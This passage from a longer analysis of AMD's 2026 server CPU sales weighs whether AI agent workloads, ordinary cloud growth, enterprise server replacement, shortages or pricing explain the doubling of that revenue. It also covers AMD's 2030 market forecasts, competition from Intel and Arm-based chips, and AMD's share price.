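| Growth in AMD's server CPU units | Increase in revenue per chip |
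|---|---|
| 20%, the same as the market | 67% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 67% | 20% |
| 100% | none |

If AMD's unit sales grew at the same rate as the market's, the extra units alone would have raised its revenue by 20%. The other 80 percentage points of growth would have come from higher revenue per chip.

The 67% row is a plausible upper limit for AMD's unit growth. If AMD made 30% of the chips a year earlier and Intel's shipments stayed flat, all the growth in the market would be AMD's, and its units would be up by two thirds. AMD must therefore have earned at least 20% more per chip, unless Intel's shipments fell or AMD started from a much smaller share.

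A customer can pay more per chip because prices have risen or because the chip is bigger. Revenue can double either way, but the difference matters for Papermaster's argument. If AMD sold 20% more chips and each had 67% more cores, its customers got twice as many cores as the year before. If it sold 20% more of the same chips at higher prices, they got only 20% more cores.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, gives a rough check on whether higher prices drove the doubling. AMD's adjusted gross margin rose by 1.9 points to 56%. If units had grown 20% and the rest of the doubling had come from charging more for the same chips, the price rise would have brought in about $1.9 billion at no extra cost, based on The Next Platform's estimate of last year's sales.

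AMD's gross profit rose by about $2.5 billion in total, on $4.1 billion of extra revenue. That would leave $0.6 billion of profit on the other $2.3 billion, a margin of 28%. GPUs may well be less profitable than CPUs, but probably not by that much. More likely, a good part of the increase came from bigger chips, which cost more to make.

A move from older models to Turin is a likelier cause of the shift to bigger chips than the arrival of Venice, AMD's sixth and newest generation. Venice began to bring in revenue only in the third quarter, so most of the bigger chips were from earlier generations.

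AMD expects spending on AI accelerators to grow by more than 45% a year. If it grew by 45% in the year to the third quarter, and the average accelerator's price rose by less than about a fifth, accelerator shipments grew faster than x86 server CPU shipments. The number of x86 server CPUs sold per accelerator would then have fallen, even as AMD was predicting a move toward one CPU per GPU.

Counting Arm-based CPUs could change this result, because Mercury's figure excludes them and Nvidia and Amazon both use them. The number of CPU cores per accelerator may also have risen while the number of CPU chips per accelerator fell.

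### What is behind the growth

Agents plausibly caused some of the growth. Su, who sees the orders, said agent workloads contributed significantly in the third quarter. But AMD's server CPU revenue had already set a record in every quarter from the second quarter of 2025 through the second quarter of 2026, a run that began about a year before AMD doubled its market forecast and gave agents as the reason.

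Ordinary cloud growth accounts for another part of the increase. On the August call, Su said that healthcare, financial, media and technology companies had added tens of millions of instances (virtual machines that customers rent) in a quarter. Cloud providers were also offering new EPYC instances for databases and storage. Some of those databases may serve agents, but companies were moving their software to the cloud long before agents existed.

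A third cause may be that enterprises are switching to AMD's chips. AMD's cloud and enterprise sales both grew by more than 70% in the second quarter, and both more than doubled in the third. If agents at AI companies and cloud providers were the main reason for AMD's growth, cloud sales should have grown much faster than enterprise sales. Su didn't give exact rates, so one may still have grown much faster than the other. She said AMD had added dozens of first-time customers in finance, communications, retail and healthcare, and that existing customers were moving more of their systems to its chips.

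That sounds like companies replacing old servers and changing supplier at the same time. One new server can often do the work of several old ones, so replacing them would lead to modest growth in units and high revenue per chip. Buying racks of dense CPUs for sandboxes would produce much the same figures.

Enterprises use agents too, and some may be replacing old servers to make room for them. If a bank replaces ten-year-old servers and runs agents on the new ones, the purchase is both a replacement and an investment in agents. AMD can fairly count it as agent demand, but the bank might have bought the servers anyway.

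Supply has limited sales throughout. In August, Su said CPUs were short because much of the growth in demand had come as a surprise. AMD expected server revenue to grow by more than 80% in the second half of the year, partly because supply was improving, and third-quarter growth exceeded that. Wheatley reports that Su visited Taiwan, where TSMC makes AMD's chips, to meet suppliers in October. When a company can sell everything it makes, its growth depends on how fast production increases, so sales figures don't show how far demand exceeds supply.

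Shortages also help raise AMD's revenue per chip, because the company has less need to offer discounts and can use scarce factory capacity for its most profitable models. The margin estimate suggests that price rises alone don't explain the increase, but it can't rule out smaller ones.

Fear of a shortage can also increase orders temporarily. A company that needs 1,000 CPUs next year may order them now, or order from both AMD and Intel and cancel one order later. Su reported record sell-through to enterprises, meaning sales by server makers and distributors to the final customer, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind among enterprises. The chips were not just piling up in the sellers' warehouses, but the final customers may still have bought early.

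Asked whether customers would have the money and land for 2027, Su told analysts that AMD knows which cloud data centers its GPUs are going to. She didn't say the same about CPUs. A GPU without power and cooling is easy to spot in a customer's plans, but a cloud company can put spare CPU servers into general use and fill them over time.

High memory prices may be limiting server CPU sales. Su blamed memory and component costs for weak PC demand, and sandboxes also need a lot of memory. If memory gets cheaper, operators could buy more CPU servers even if the way agents work doesn't change.

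All of these causes probably contributed. Agents may well explain why cloud companies raised their plans during 2026, but they are unlikely to explain most of the doubling, because enterprise sales grew similarly and the run of records began in 2025.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

AMD could show how much of the growth came from sandboxes by reporting CPU sales separately for head nodes, general-purpose servers and sandboxes, the categories it already uses in its market forecast. On the earnings calls, Su instead described growth by customer type, cloud or enterprise. But AMD may not always know what a cloud company uses a chip for, especially when the company moves servers between tasks.

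Sales of Helion, AMD's planned rack for agents, should be clearer evidence of demand from agents, because a customer that buys whole racks of CPUs designed for agents will probably use them for that. A version without GPUs holds up to 144 Venice chips, with nearly 74,000 threads in total. Su said the first Helion systems would ship in the fourth quarter, so they contributed nothing to the doubling in the third.

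Other evidence would have to come from customers. Cloud companies could publish how many servers they retire for each one they install, which would show how much of their buying is replacement. Tracking the average price of a single Turin model each quarter would distinguish price rises from a shift to bigger chips. If customers have been ordering early, cancellations should rise once supply catches up. If they are ordering because of agents, the new cores should be reserved for sandboxes soon after they arrive, even if the cores are not busy.

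The most direct evidence that agents have raised CPU sales would be a large purchase that the buyer said was for running agents. The deal OpenAI and Amazon announced in November 2025 comes close because its CPUs were for agents, but OpenAI is renting that capacity and may never use all of it. Amazon could also meet part of the demand with its own Arm-based chips, which would not increase AMD's sales.

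The customer deals in AMD's August results are mostly about GPUs. Anthropic is to deploy up to two gigawatts of them in Helios racks, and Microsoft will use Helios at scale. The Microsoft deal also includes two new series of CPU-based virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud service, but AMD gave no quantity and did not mention agents. The Helios deals will raise CPU sales too, but only at the old ratio of head-node CPUs to GPUs.

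### AMD's forecast for 2030

AMD's forecast for the server CPU market has risen even faster than its sales. AMD earlier forecast growth of 18% a year, which would take the market from about $26 billion in 2025 to $60 billion in 2030. On 5 May 2026, it doubled the 2030 forecast to over $120 billion. Duprey (2026), in *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD’s AI Juggernaut*, calls this a reset of the ceiling on AMD's server business. Eleven weeks later, AMD raised the forecast to about $220 billion, with growth of more than 50% a year. Su repeated that figure in November.

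AMD nearly doubled its forecast of 2030 CPU spending in eleven weeks, and agents can't have changed enough in that time to explain the increase. More likely, AMD revised the forecast because customers planned to buy more, perhaps partly because they feared shortages. The forecast is also in dollars, so an expected rise in prices would increase it even if the expected number of cores stayed the same.

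If unit shipments kept growing by 20% a year, the industry would ship about 2.5 times as many server CPUs in 2030 as in 2025. Revenue per chip would then have to be about 3.4 times as high to reach the $220 billion in AMD's July forecast. Chips with more cores could account for some of that increase, but probably not all, so AMD must expect shipments to grow much faster or prices to rise. Arm-based CPUs could add to shipments, since Mercury's 20% figure excludes them.

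An average annual growth rate also doesn't show how growth varies from year to year. The Next Platform made this point about AMD's earlier forecasts, and expected AI spending to grow faster in the first couple of years than later. AMD's plan to double its server revenue in 2027 is consistent with this. Slower growth after 2027 would not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

In the same July slides, AMD forecast that spending on AI accelerators would rise from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. The table compares this with the CPU forecast.

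| | 2025 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center CPUs | $26 billion | $220 billion | 8.5× |
| AI accelerators | $200 billion | $1,400 billion | 7× |
| CPU spending per $100 spent on accelerators | $13 | $16 | 1.2× |

By AMD's own numbers, CPU spending grows only slightly faster than accelerator spending. The CPU share of the combined total rises from about 12% to 14%. Buyers spend about six extra dollars on accelerators for each extra dollar they spend on CPUs.

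This is a much smaller shift than a move from one CPU per eight GPUs to one per GPU. If the relative prices of CPUs and accelerators stayed the same, the forecast would imply only about 20% more CPUs per accelerator across the whole market. The two claims can still be compatible, because the old ratio counted head nodes, while the $26 billion also includes general-purpose servers. CPUs for AI could grow greatly from a small base without changing the overall balance much.

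The earlier $60 billion forecast allows a rough estimate of how much agents add. If it represents the market without that extra demand, agents account for most of the other $160 billion, or about $11 for every $100 spent on accelerators. This overstates their share if AMD also raised its expectations for prices or ordinary servers. In August, Su said that agents were the largest of the three pieces of the CPU market in the forecast. That piece must be more than a third of the $220 billion total, so AMD's own figure for agent CPUs is over $73 billion.

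AMD treats CPUs as an addition to GPUs in both its forecast and its own targets. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* reports a target of about $70 billion in data-center revenue for 2027, with a little over $40 billion from GPUs and most of the rest from server CPUs. AMD therefore expects to earn more from GPUs, even though its traditional strength is CPUs. It set that target before raising its outlook for both in November.

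AMD's forecast assumes that customers will find the money and electricity for both CPUs and GPUs, so it doesn't rule out CPUs displacing GPUs. It puts combined spending at $1.6 trillion in 2030, about seven times the 2025 level. If customers can afford only half of that, they will have to choose between CPUs and GPUs.

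## Which companies' CPUs the agents run on

Papermaster's point that agents' work already runs on x86 favors Intel as much as AMD, because programs compiled for one company's server CPUs generally run on the other's. The point also applies better to old business software than to new sandboxes, which often run just as well on Arm-based chips. AMD is gaining share, but it shipped only about a third of x86 server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026. It is closer to the lead that Papermaster forecast in July in revenue than in units.

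### What ties software to x86

To run an x86 program on an Arm chip, the owner has to recompile it or use an emulator. Recompiling translates the program's source code into Arm instructions. An emulator translates the x86 instructions as the program runs, which usually slows it down a lot.

Recompiling a program is often the easiest part of moving it from x86 to Arm. A bank may depend on a program whose supplier sells only an x86 version, or whose source code nobody can find. Some programs contain sections that engineers wrote by hand for x86 to make them faster. Others have worked for years only because x86 chips keep memory operations in a stricter order than Arm chips do. On Arm they may fail once in a million runs, and faults that rare are very hard to trace. The company also has to test everything again. Papermaster told Furrier that enterprises won't move their existing systems, and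 these difficulties make his claim believable.

Even so, some large business programs have moved to Arm chips. In Awad's *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, an executive at the software company SAP describes a successful deployment of SAP HANA, its main database, on Amazon's Arm-based Graviton chips. SAP was a launch partner for Arm's own CPU, and the executive doesn't mention how long the move took or how many customers run HANA on Graviton. But HANA is the kind of program Papermaster had in mind when he said that "everything runs on x86 CPU".

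Most of what an agent needs in a sandbox is easier to move. A Python script is text that a program called an interpreter reads and carries out, so the same script can run on any chip with an interpreter. Linux and the common compilers, databases and web servers have had Arm versions for years. Python libraries with compiled parts can cause trouble, though the popular ones come in both x86 and Arm versions. A container image also holds compiled programs, so the operator has to build a second image for Arm. This is simple but becomes tedious with thousands of images, and in *AgentCgroup* every task had its own image.

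If a company's product runs on x86 servers, its coding agents should test it in x86 sandboxes, or they may miss faults that appear only on x86. Likewise, a company that rents Arm-based Graviton machines would want Arm sandboxes.

An agent can also run on one kind of chip and use a program on another. If the harness and sandbox are on an Arm server and the customer database is on an x86 server, the query travels between them as ordinary network traffic. Papermaster's argument is strong for the database but weak for the sandbox, which is what AMD expects operators to buy new racks for.

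Agents may even loosen older software's tie to x86. Porting a program means recompiling it, running the tests and fixing what fails, which coding agents already do. Papermaster said agents had cut some of AMD's engineering work from many months to weeks. If they do the same for porting, x86 will protect AMD and Intel less than it used to. Much of the porting work also needs to be done only once, because a program that runs on one Arm server chip will usually run on the others. Arm's *Hot Chips 2026* calls this common software base a strategic advantage, though Arm earns money from the chips that use it.

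### Intel and the Arm-based rivals

Intel has the largest base of existing customers. According to TrendForce, its Xeon chips long held over 95% of the data-center CPU market, and AMD gained significant share only after manufacturing problems delayed a generation of Intel chips in 2021. Many of the half-idle racks that Papermaster hopes agents will fill must therefore contain Intel chips. Neither company sells anything when agents start running on those racks. When the owner replaces a rack, AMD and Intel can both compete for the order without asking the customer to change any software.

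Intel is also benefiting from the current demand. Its data-center revenue grew 59% in the second quarter, and it has reportedly signed ten long-term CPU supply agreements, including one with Google (Martin, *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*, 2026). TrendForce had warned that manufacturing problems might delay mass production of Intel's next two server chips until 2027. Intel has since launched the first of them, the 288-core Xeon 6+ (TweakTown, *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*, 2026).

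Nvidia, which dominates the GPU market, began selling its Arm-based Vera CPU on its own in March 2026. TrendForce lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Oracle and several companies that rent out GPUs among the early partners. Vera can share memory with Nvidia's GPUs over a link that carries 1.8 terabytes a second. That link is valuable in a head node but doesn't help a sandbox running in a separate CPU rack. For those racks, Nvidia's main commercial advantage is probably that customers already buy its GPUs.

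Arm announced its own chip, the AGI CPU, in the same month, after 35 years of licensing designs to other companies. Awad, who runs Arm's cloud business, names Meta as lead partner and customer. Meta helped develop the chip and plans to use it alongside its own AI accelerators. OpenAI is another launch partner, and one of its executives said the chip would strengthen "the orchestration layer that coordinates large scale AI workloads".

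The cloud companies compete with AMD but are also its largest customers. Amazon has the 192-core Graviton5, Microsoft the 132-core Cobalt 200, and Google the Axion family. They use these Arm chips in their own data centers and rent them out at prices they set, so they can make an Arm machine the cheapest place to run a sandbox. A customer who rents a sandbox by the second may never learn which chip it runs on.

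The big buyers appear on several suppliers' customer lists, so the lists are weak evidence of who is winning. Meta is testing AMD's Venice in its labs, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). OpenAI uses AMD's Turin as a head-node CPU and also backs Arm's chip. Oracle is an early partner for Vera and a customer for AMD's Helios racks. CPUs are in short supply, which gives large operators good reason to keep two or three suppliers.

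AMD's position looks strongest among ordinary enterprises, the customers for whom moving away from x86 costs the most. According to AMD, the research firm Gartner named it "the company to beat" in enterprise AI server CPUs in June 2026. That is an analyst's opinion rather than a measurement.

### Many cores or fast cores

Chip designers disagree about how to design a CPU for agents. One approach fits in as many cores per watt as possible, so that a server can hold many sandboxes. The other uses fewer, faster cores, so that each tool call finishes sooner and GPUs sit idle less. The table compares four chips, using core counts and power ratings from AMD and TrendForce.

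| Chip | Cores | Threads | Rated power | Cores per watt | Threads per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Venice, densest model | 256 | 512 | 400 W | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Intel Xeon 6+ | 288 | 288 | about 450 W | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 136 | 300 W | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 176 | 450 W | 0.20 | 0.39 |

AMD and Intel tie on cores per watt. AMD bases its agents-per-watt claims on threads per watt, where it leads Intel only because it runs two threads on each core. The power ratings also aren't quite comparable, because with Venice AMD switched from thermal design power, the industry's usual rating, to its own "default CPU power", but its figures for rivals still use thermal design power.

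Core counts also don't measure how fast each core is. In slides from its July launch, AMD claims that Venice has up to 1.2 times Vera's single-core performance and up to 2.2 times its total throughput. Both figures are AMD's own estimates on SPECint 2026, a standard set of test programs that contains no agents. The single-core estimate is for a 96-core Venice, while the throughput estimate is for the 256-core model.

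By AMD's own numbers, the larger chip, which the company recommends for sandboxes, has 2.2 times the throughput of Nvidia's Vera with 2.9 times as many cores. Each of its cores therefore does about three quarters as much work as a Vera core when all are busy.

For most sandboxes, the dense Venice's slower cores hardly matter. A test run that keeps one core busy for 10 seconds on Vera would take about 13 seconds on the dense Venice. If tools take a quarter of the agent's time, the whole task takes about 8% longer, but the chip gets through more than twice as much work. In the experiment by Adiletta and colleagues, cores running at 2.2 times the speed made a single agent only 15% faster, which also suggests that fast cores have limited value here.

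Fast cores are more useful in a head node, where Chung and colleagues showed that a CPU delay can leave eight GPUs idle. They may also help in reinforcement learning if a training step has to wait for the slowest of many test runs. Shorter tool calls also free memory sooner on crowded GPUs.

Judging by the companies' product lists, no single CPU design suits every job. AMD has separate models for head nodes and sandboxes, and Arm sells the AGI CPU with 136, 128 or 64 cores, all rated at 300 watts. The 64-core version has about twice as much memory bandwidth per core, which suits programs that move a lot of data.

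Arm calls the 136-core version's bandwidth of 6 gigabytes a second per core "class-leading". Venice, which AMD launched four months later, has up to 1.6 terabytes a second for 256 cores, or slightly more than 6 gigabytes each. Arm's chip has the advantage only in bandwidth per thread, because two threads on an AMD core share that core's bandwidth. Sharing a core is also a drawback for an operator that has promised each customer a steady speed, because an agent on one thread can slow down when the other thread is busy.

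Arm claims more than twice the performance per rack of the latest x86 systems, while AMD claims up to 2.8 times as many agents per watt as Arm. The claims conflict less than they seem to because Arm's covers "industry-standard workloads" in a full rack, while AMD's is based on thread counts and covers only the CPU. Arm's figure is also an internal estimate from March, before Venice existed. No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of the same agents on Venice, Vera and the AGI CPU.

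A comparison of CPU power can leave out half the power a rack is designed for. Arm's air-cooled rack, for example, holds 60 AGI CPUs, which would draw 18 kilowatts at their rated power, but the rack is designed for 36. The other half has to cover memory, networking, cooling fans and a safety margin. A CPU that draws 20% less power might therefore reduce the rack's power by only about 10%.

### Why Arm's share of server revenue is so high

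Arm-based servers took more than 45% of server revenue, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Shilov (2026) in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*. The figure is weak evidence that customers are leaving x86 in large numbers, because it measures the price of whole servers. Many of the most expensive servers hold Nvidia GPUs and an Arm-based Nvidia CPU, and IDC's method credits the entire price to Arm. Shilov also attributes the shift to GPU clusters.

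Suppose one Arm-based server with four GPUs costs $200,000, and ten ordinary x86 servers cost $20,000 each. Arm-based servers then account for half the revenue but only one of the eleven servers. If the buyer had chosen an x86 CPU for the GPU server, x86 servers would account for all the revenue, although only one CPU would have changed.

In the Computex keynote *LIVE*, however, Intel's chief executive, Tan (2026), cited another IDC forecast, in which eight of every ten servers installed through 2030 are x86. Tan had reason to choose a figure that flatters Intel, but it can be correct along with the 45%, because it is a share of servers and the 45% is a share of dollars.

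Unit shipments better show how many CPUs use Arm. Arm-based chips made up 17.7% of server CPU shipments in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Achieves Record Server CPU Market Share in Q1 2026* on WhatPSU, a minor site that cites Mercury Research. TweakTown reports that Arm server shipments had nearly doubled in a year, and that Mercury considers its Arm estimates somewhat uncertain. If Arm shipments doubled again while x86 shipments grew by 20%, Arm would have about 26% of server CPU shipments by early 2027.

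Even the 17.7% doesn't show how many agents run on Arm. Some of those chips are head nodes in Nvidia's GPU servers, and others run websites and databases for cloud customers.

### Whether AMD leads the server market

On 9 July, Papermaster said AMD was probably on a path to server leadership "in the next few months". He most likely meant leadership in revenue. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026) reports Mercury's first-quarter figures, the latest available when he spoke. AMD had 33.2% of x86 server units and 46.2% of revenue. Its revenue share had risen five points in one quarter, and another rise of that size would have taken it to about 51%, just ahead of Intel.

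AMD's slides two weeks later correctly labeled the 46% as revenue share, but some of the coverage dropped that label. The headline of 快科技's Chinese news report *AMD宣布：数据中心CPU拿下全球46%份额* (2026) says AMD has taken 46% of the world's data-center CPUs, and the report gives AMD's unit share, 33%, only in its last paragraphs.

*AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports Mercury's third-quarter figure for AMD's share of server CPUs, 35.5%. This is a unit share. It follows Mercury's unit shares of 33.2% in the first quarter and 34.5% in the second, and TechSpot confirms that these reports count shipments. If 35.5% were a revenue share, AMD would have lost about 11 points in two quarters of record server sales. Jon Peddie Research (2026), which also tracks chip shipments, similarly puts AMD at 34.1% of 8.13 million server CPUs.

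| Measure | Quarter of 2026 | AMD | Intel | Arm-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86 units, Mercury | Third | 35.5% | 64.5% | left out |
| x86 units, Jon Peddie Research | Third | 34.1% | 65.9% | left out |
| x86 units, adjusted for accounting, Mercury | Second | 46.4% | 53.6% | left out |
| x86 revenue, Mercury | First | 46.2% | 53.8% | left out |
| All server units, WhatPSU | First | 27.4% | 54.9% | 17.7% |

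The forecast has been wrong so far by unit share, the usual measure, and will almost certainly stay wrong for the rest of the year. AMD has been gaining a little over one percentage point a quarter, and at that rate it would need about three more years to pass Intel.

The adjusted count is much closer. Martin says Intel includes CPUs for networking and storage equipment in its data-center figures, while AMD counts similar chips in its embedded business. If both companies counted these chips the same way, AMD's unit share in the second quarter would have been 46.4%, up 2.9 points in three months. It is close to AMD's 46.2% revenue share only by coincidence. Two more quarters of similar gains would put AMD ahead around the end of 2026. The adjusted count is arguably fairer because it treats the two companies alike, but it isn't what most people mean by server market share.

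There is no firm figure for AMD's revenue share in the third quarter, but one can estimate it. In the first quarter, AMD earned about 1.73 times as much per chip as Intel:

(46.2 ÷ 53.8) ÷ (33.2 ÷ 66.8) = 1.73.

AMD would have had about 49% of revenue in the third quarter with 35.5% of units and the same price advantage. It would have needed 1.82 times its competitors' average revenue per chip to reach half.

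That estimate may be too high, because Intel's revenue per chip has been rising too, perhaps faster than AMD's. Mercury's second-quarter figures imply that Intel's server shipments grew only about 8% in a year, while its data-center revenue grew 59%. AMD's shipments grew about 52% and its server revenue over 70%. The comparison is rough because Intel's data-center business sells more than CPUs, but AMD's revenue share could have stalled even as its unit share rose. A first lead over Intel in server revenue would also have been big news in November, but Tom's Hardware led its third-quarter report with Intel's recovery in the overall CPU market.

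The forecast has therefore probably not come true measured by revenue either, though it could within a quarter or two. Papermaster said "probably" and gave no exact date, and fourth-quarter figures won't appear until early 2027.

Shortages make all these market shares harder to interpret. Jon Peddie Research reports that demand for server CPUs still exceeded supply in the third quarter. When AMD and Intel can sell nearly everything they make, market share depends partly on how many chips each can supply, and a customer who prefers AMD may have to buy Intel. AMD could gain share because TSMC gives it more capacity, or lose share because Intel fixes its manufacturing, even if no buyer changes its mind about which chip suits agents.

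The share figures also help explain why AMD's server revenue doubled. AMD's unit share a year earlier was probably about 28%, since it was 27.2% the quarter before that and 28.8% the quarter after. The market grew 20%, so AMD's shipments must have grown by about half and its revenue per chip by about a third. Taking share from Intel added more to AMD's shipments than the market's growth did.

Jon Peddie Research says the ratio of GPUs to CPUs rose in cloud inference even as data centers kept installing CPUs, but AMD expects that ratio to fall as agents spread. The finding covers all cloud inference, including ordinary chat, so the ratio may still be falling in agent systems, though not yet by enough to lower the overall ratio.

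Counting Arm-based chips lowers AMD's share of first-quarter units from 33% to 27%. It doesn't change whether AMD is ahead of Intel, because Arm's portion is divided among Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. But if operators put most new sandboxes on Arm-based chips such as Graviton, Vera or the AGI CPU, AMD could overtake Intel and still supply a shrinking share of the CPUs that agents use.

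## How the argument relates to AMD's trillion-dollar valuation

Papermaster's explanation for AMD's rise is plausible but very incomplete. Investors bid up shares of CPU makers in the spring of 2026 on news about agents, but AMD was also winning very large GPU orders, and chip stocks were rising sharply overall. AMD's market value passed $1 trillion in September. By early December it had fallen to about $735 billion, less than on the day of the talk, although AMD's server CPU sales had more than doubled in a year.

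### Who mentioned a trillion dollars

The trillion-dollar figure came from Jalbout, who told Papermaster he couldn't call AMD an underdog when it was "nearly a trillion in market value". Jalbout was rounding up, since AMD was worth roughly $815 billion at the price he gave, about $500 a share. Papermaster didn't repeat the figure. In *AI Compute*, he responds by citing AMD's years of work on CPUs and GPUs, then credits agents for the last six months.

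The long-term targets that Su gives investors are for AMD's results, and the company doesn't appear to have ever set one for its market value. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Is AMD the Next $1 Trillion Chip Stock* (2026) quotes her as seeing a "clear path" to more than $20 in earnings per share. AMD is still well short of that, having earned $2.09 a share in the third quarter, or a little over $8 a year at that rate. The talk of a trillion-dollar valuation came from commentators, including in that June article.

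AMD's market forecasts are also in the trillions of dollars, but they are estimates of one year's total spending across all suppliers. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can far exceed a year's sales in its market. Nvidia was worth about $5.4 trillion in September, nearly four times AMD's forecast for worldwide spending on AI accelerators in 2030.

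### The share price in 2026

AMD's shares rose slowly at first, then very fast. They were at $278 on 16 April, when Tom's Hardware's *AMD's market cap hits all-time high, Intel hits 25-year high* put the company's value at $454 billion. AMD's value passed $750 billion on 22 May, according to Stocktwits' *AMD Soars Past $750B Market Cap For First Time* (2026), and $900 billion on 15 June. The shares then slipped, and AMD was worth less on the day of the talk than three weeks earlier.

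The closing price on 21 September, the day AMD first passed $1 trillion in market value, comes from Smith's *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time* (2026). The October and November prices in the table come from EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026), and the January and July prices are Jalbout's round numbers. Most of the market values are based on 1.63 billion shares, the number implied by the April figures.

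| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | about $200 | about $325 billion |
| 16 April | $278 | $454 billion |
| 9 July, the talk | about $500 | about $815 billion |
| 21 September | $615.52 | $1 trillion |
| 6 October, record high | about $659 | about $1.07 trillion |
| November low | $370.40 | about $600 billion |
| 4 December | about $451 | about $735 billion |

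The last price is calculated from two reports. EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026) implies that the shares had closed at about $490 the day before, and Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, says they lost 8.01% on the day. At that price, AMD shares were down about 10% from the day of the talk but had more than doubled since early January.

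AMD's CPU business got stronger during the autumn, yet on 4 December its shares were 31% below their October high. Investors were worried about something other than weak demand for AMD's CPUs.

### How much AMD rose with other chip stocks

AMD's shares rose only slightly more than the average chipmaker's in the first four months of the year. Cyprus Mail's *AMD shares hit all time high as AI infrastructure demand surges* (2026) reports that the main US index of chip stocks had risen more than 59% by 6 May, including 38% in April. AMD was up about 66%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD forecast sparks AI-driven rally in US chipmaker stocks* (2026).

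AMD's shares then rose about 48% between 23 April and 4 December, while the index fell 7%. Investors must have seen something in AMD that they didn't see in the average chipmaker, because general enthusiasm for chips can't explain that gap.

Intel's share price is some evidence that CPUs drove AMD's rise. Between mid-April and 21 September, Intel's market value rose from about $340 billion to $648 billion, a gain of 91%, while AMD's rose 120%. Nvidia, by far the largest seller of GPUs, had gained only 5% by early May. If investors had been buying AMD only for its GPUs, Intel's rise alongside it would have been surprising. But Intel had other good news, including a report that Apple would build chips with it, and Nvidia had less room to grow because it was already worth trillions.

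### What investors were paying for

AMD's share price rose by roughly 70% between early May and 21 September, almost entirely because investors expected higher earnings, rather than because they would pay more for each dollar of earnings. BNN Bloomberg says the shares traded at about 40 times the next year's expected earnings in early May. KSL's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters story, gives 41 times on 21 September. Expected earnings per share must therefore have risen from about $9 to about $15.

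That makes the rise look less like a mania, although AMD's multiple of 41 was still two and a half times Nvidia's. The forecasts cover the whole company, so they don't show which product the extra earnings would come from.

In May, AMD raised its estimate of the 2030 server CPU market by $60 billion. If AMD won half of that increase and kept 26% as profit, its adjusted margin in the third quarter, it would earn an extra $7.8 billion a year. At 20 times earnings, which is closer to Nvidia's multiple than to AMD's, those profits would be worth about $155 billion. By this rough calculation, the new forecast would account for about a third of the roughly $490 billion rise in AMD's market value between Jalbout's two prices.

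Two weeks after the talk, AMD published a forecast $160 billion higher than the original. The same arithmetic with that forecast gives $415 billion, or 85% of the rise. Investors may well have expected a similar forecast before AMD announced it. Both results are somewhat high because profits in 2030 are worth less than profits today. Still, they suggest that Papermaster's explanation could account for a large part of the rise if investors believed AMD's forecasts.

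### GPU orders

Demand for AMD's GPUs probably explains the rest. Meta agreed to buy up to six gigawatts of them over several generations, 24/7 Wall St. reports, and Su told analysts that leading customers' forecasts exceeded AMD's original plans. Anthropic plans to deploy up to two gigawatts. Wheatley lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle among the other companies using Helios racks.

These orders also include CPUs. Using The Next Platform's figure of 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators per gigawatt, Meta's six gigawatts would mean 3 to 3.6 million GPUs. If they all went into Helios racks, which have one CPU for every four GPUs, Meta would also take 750,000 to 900,000 server CPUs. An investor who bought AMD shares because of the Meta deal was therefore betting on both GPUs and CPUs, even with no view on whether the ratio between them would change.

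Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, told BNN Bloomberg in May that AMD's story was no longer just about challenging Nvidia in GPUs and was increasingly about CPUs and GPUs together. That is close to the first half of Papermaster's answer, and it probably explains the share price better than agents alone do.

### Days with CPU news and days with GPU news

The best example of AMD's shares reacting to CPU news is from 24 April, when they rose almost 13% in the morning "on no company news", according to a CNBC headline listed alongside Yahoo! Finance's *Advanced Micro Devices (AMD)*. The evening before, Intel's executives had told analysts that agents were pushing the ratio of CPUs to GPUs toward one to one. Investors were probably applying Intel's news to AMD, the other big maker of x86 CPUs. However, the chip index also rose 38% that month.

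News about GPUs has moved the shares about as much. AMD's shares jumped when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, although his departure was unrelated to how many CPUs an agent needs. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) reports that the shares fell 8.75% the next day, wiping out the gain.

Most days are harder to classify. On 21 September, when AMD passed $1 trillion, Smith credited demand for its GPUs. The Reuters story mentioned complete systems and demand for CPUs, and quoted a fund manager who said money was "moving back into the AI trade". Ruberry (2026), in *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*, pointed to the popularity of Meta's Muse assistant, which needs both GPUs and CPUs. Intel rose 12% that day and Arm 14%, both more than AMD's 10%, which fits the CPU explanation. But the reporters each gave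 a different reason for the same rise in AMD's share price.

Some of the events credited with raising AMD's valuation explain little of the rise. AMD's market value passed $750 billion on the day Su said the CPU market would grow 35% a year, but AMD had published that forecast more than two weeks earlier. Stocktwits' *AMD Tops $900B Market Cap For First Time* (2026) links the next milestone to the launch of a $3,999 desktop computer for developers, but AMD would have to sell an enormous number of them to affect a valuation that large.

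Share prices also depend on how news compares with what investors expected. In August, AMD reported that data-center revenue had doubled, and its shares fell. In November, it reported nearly the same growth, and they rose 5% in late trading. Two days later, the chip index lost 12.25%. Moadel (2026), in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*, attributes the sell-off to political fears. The whole sector can move that much in a day for reasons unrelated to any one product, so a few 5% or 10% moves are very weak evidence about CPUs and GPUs.

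### Intel's fall

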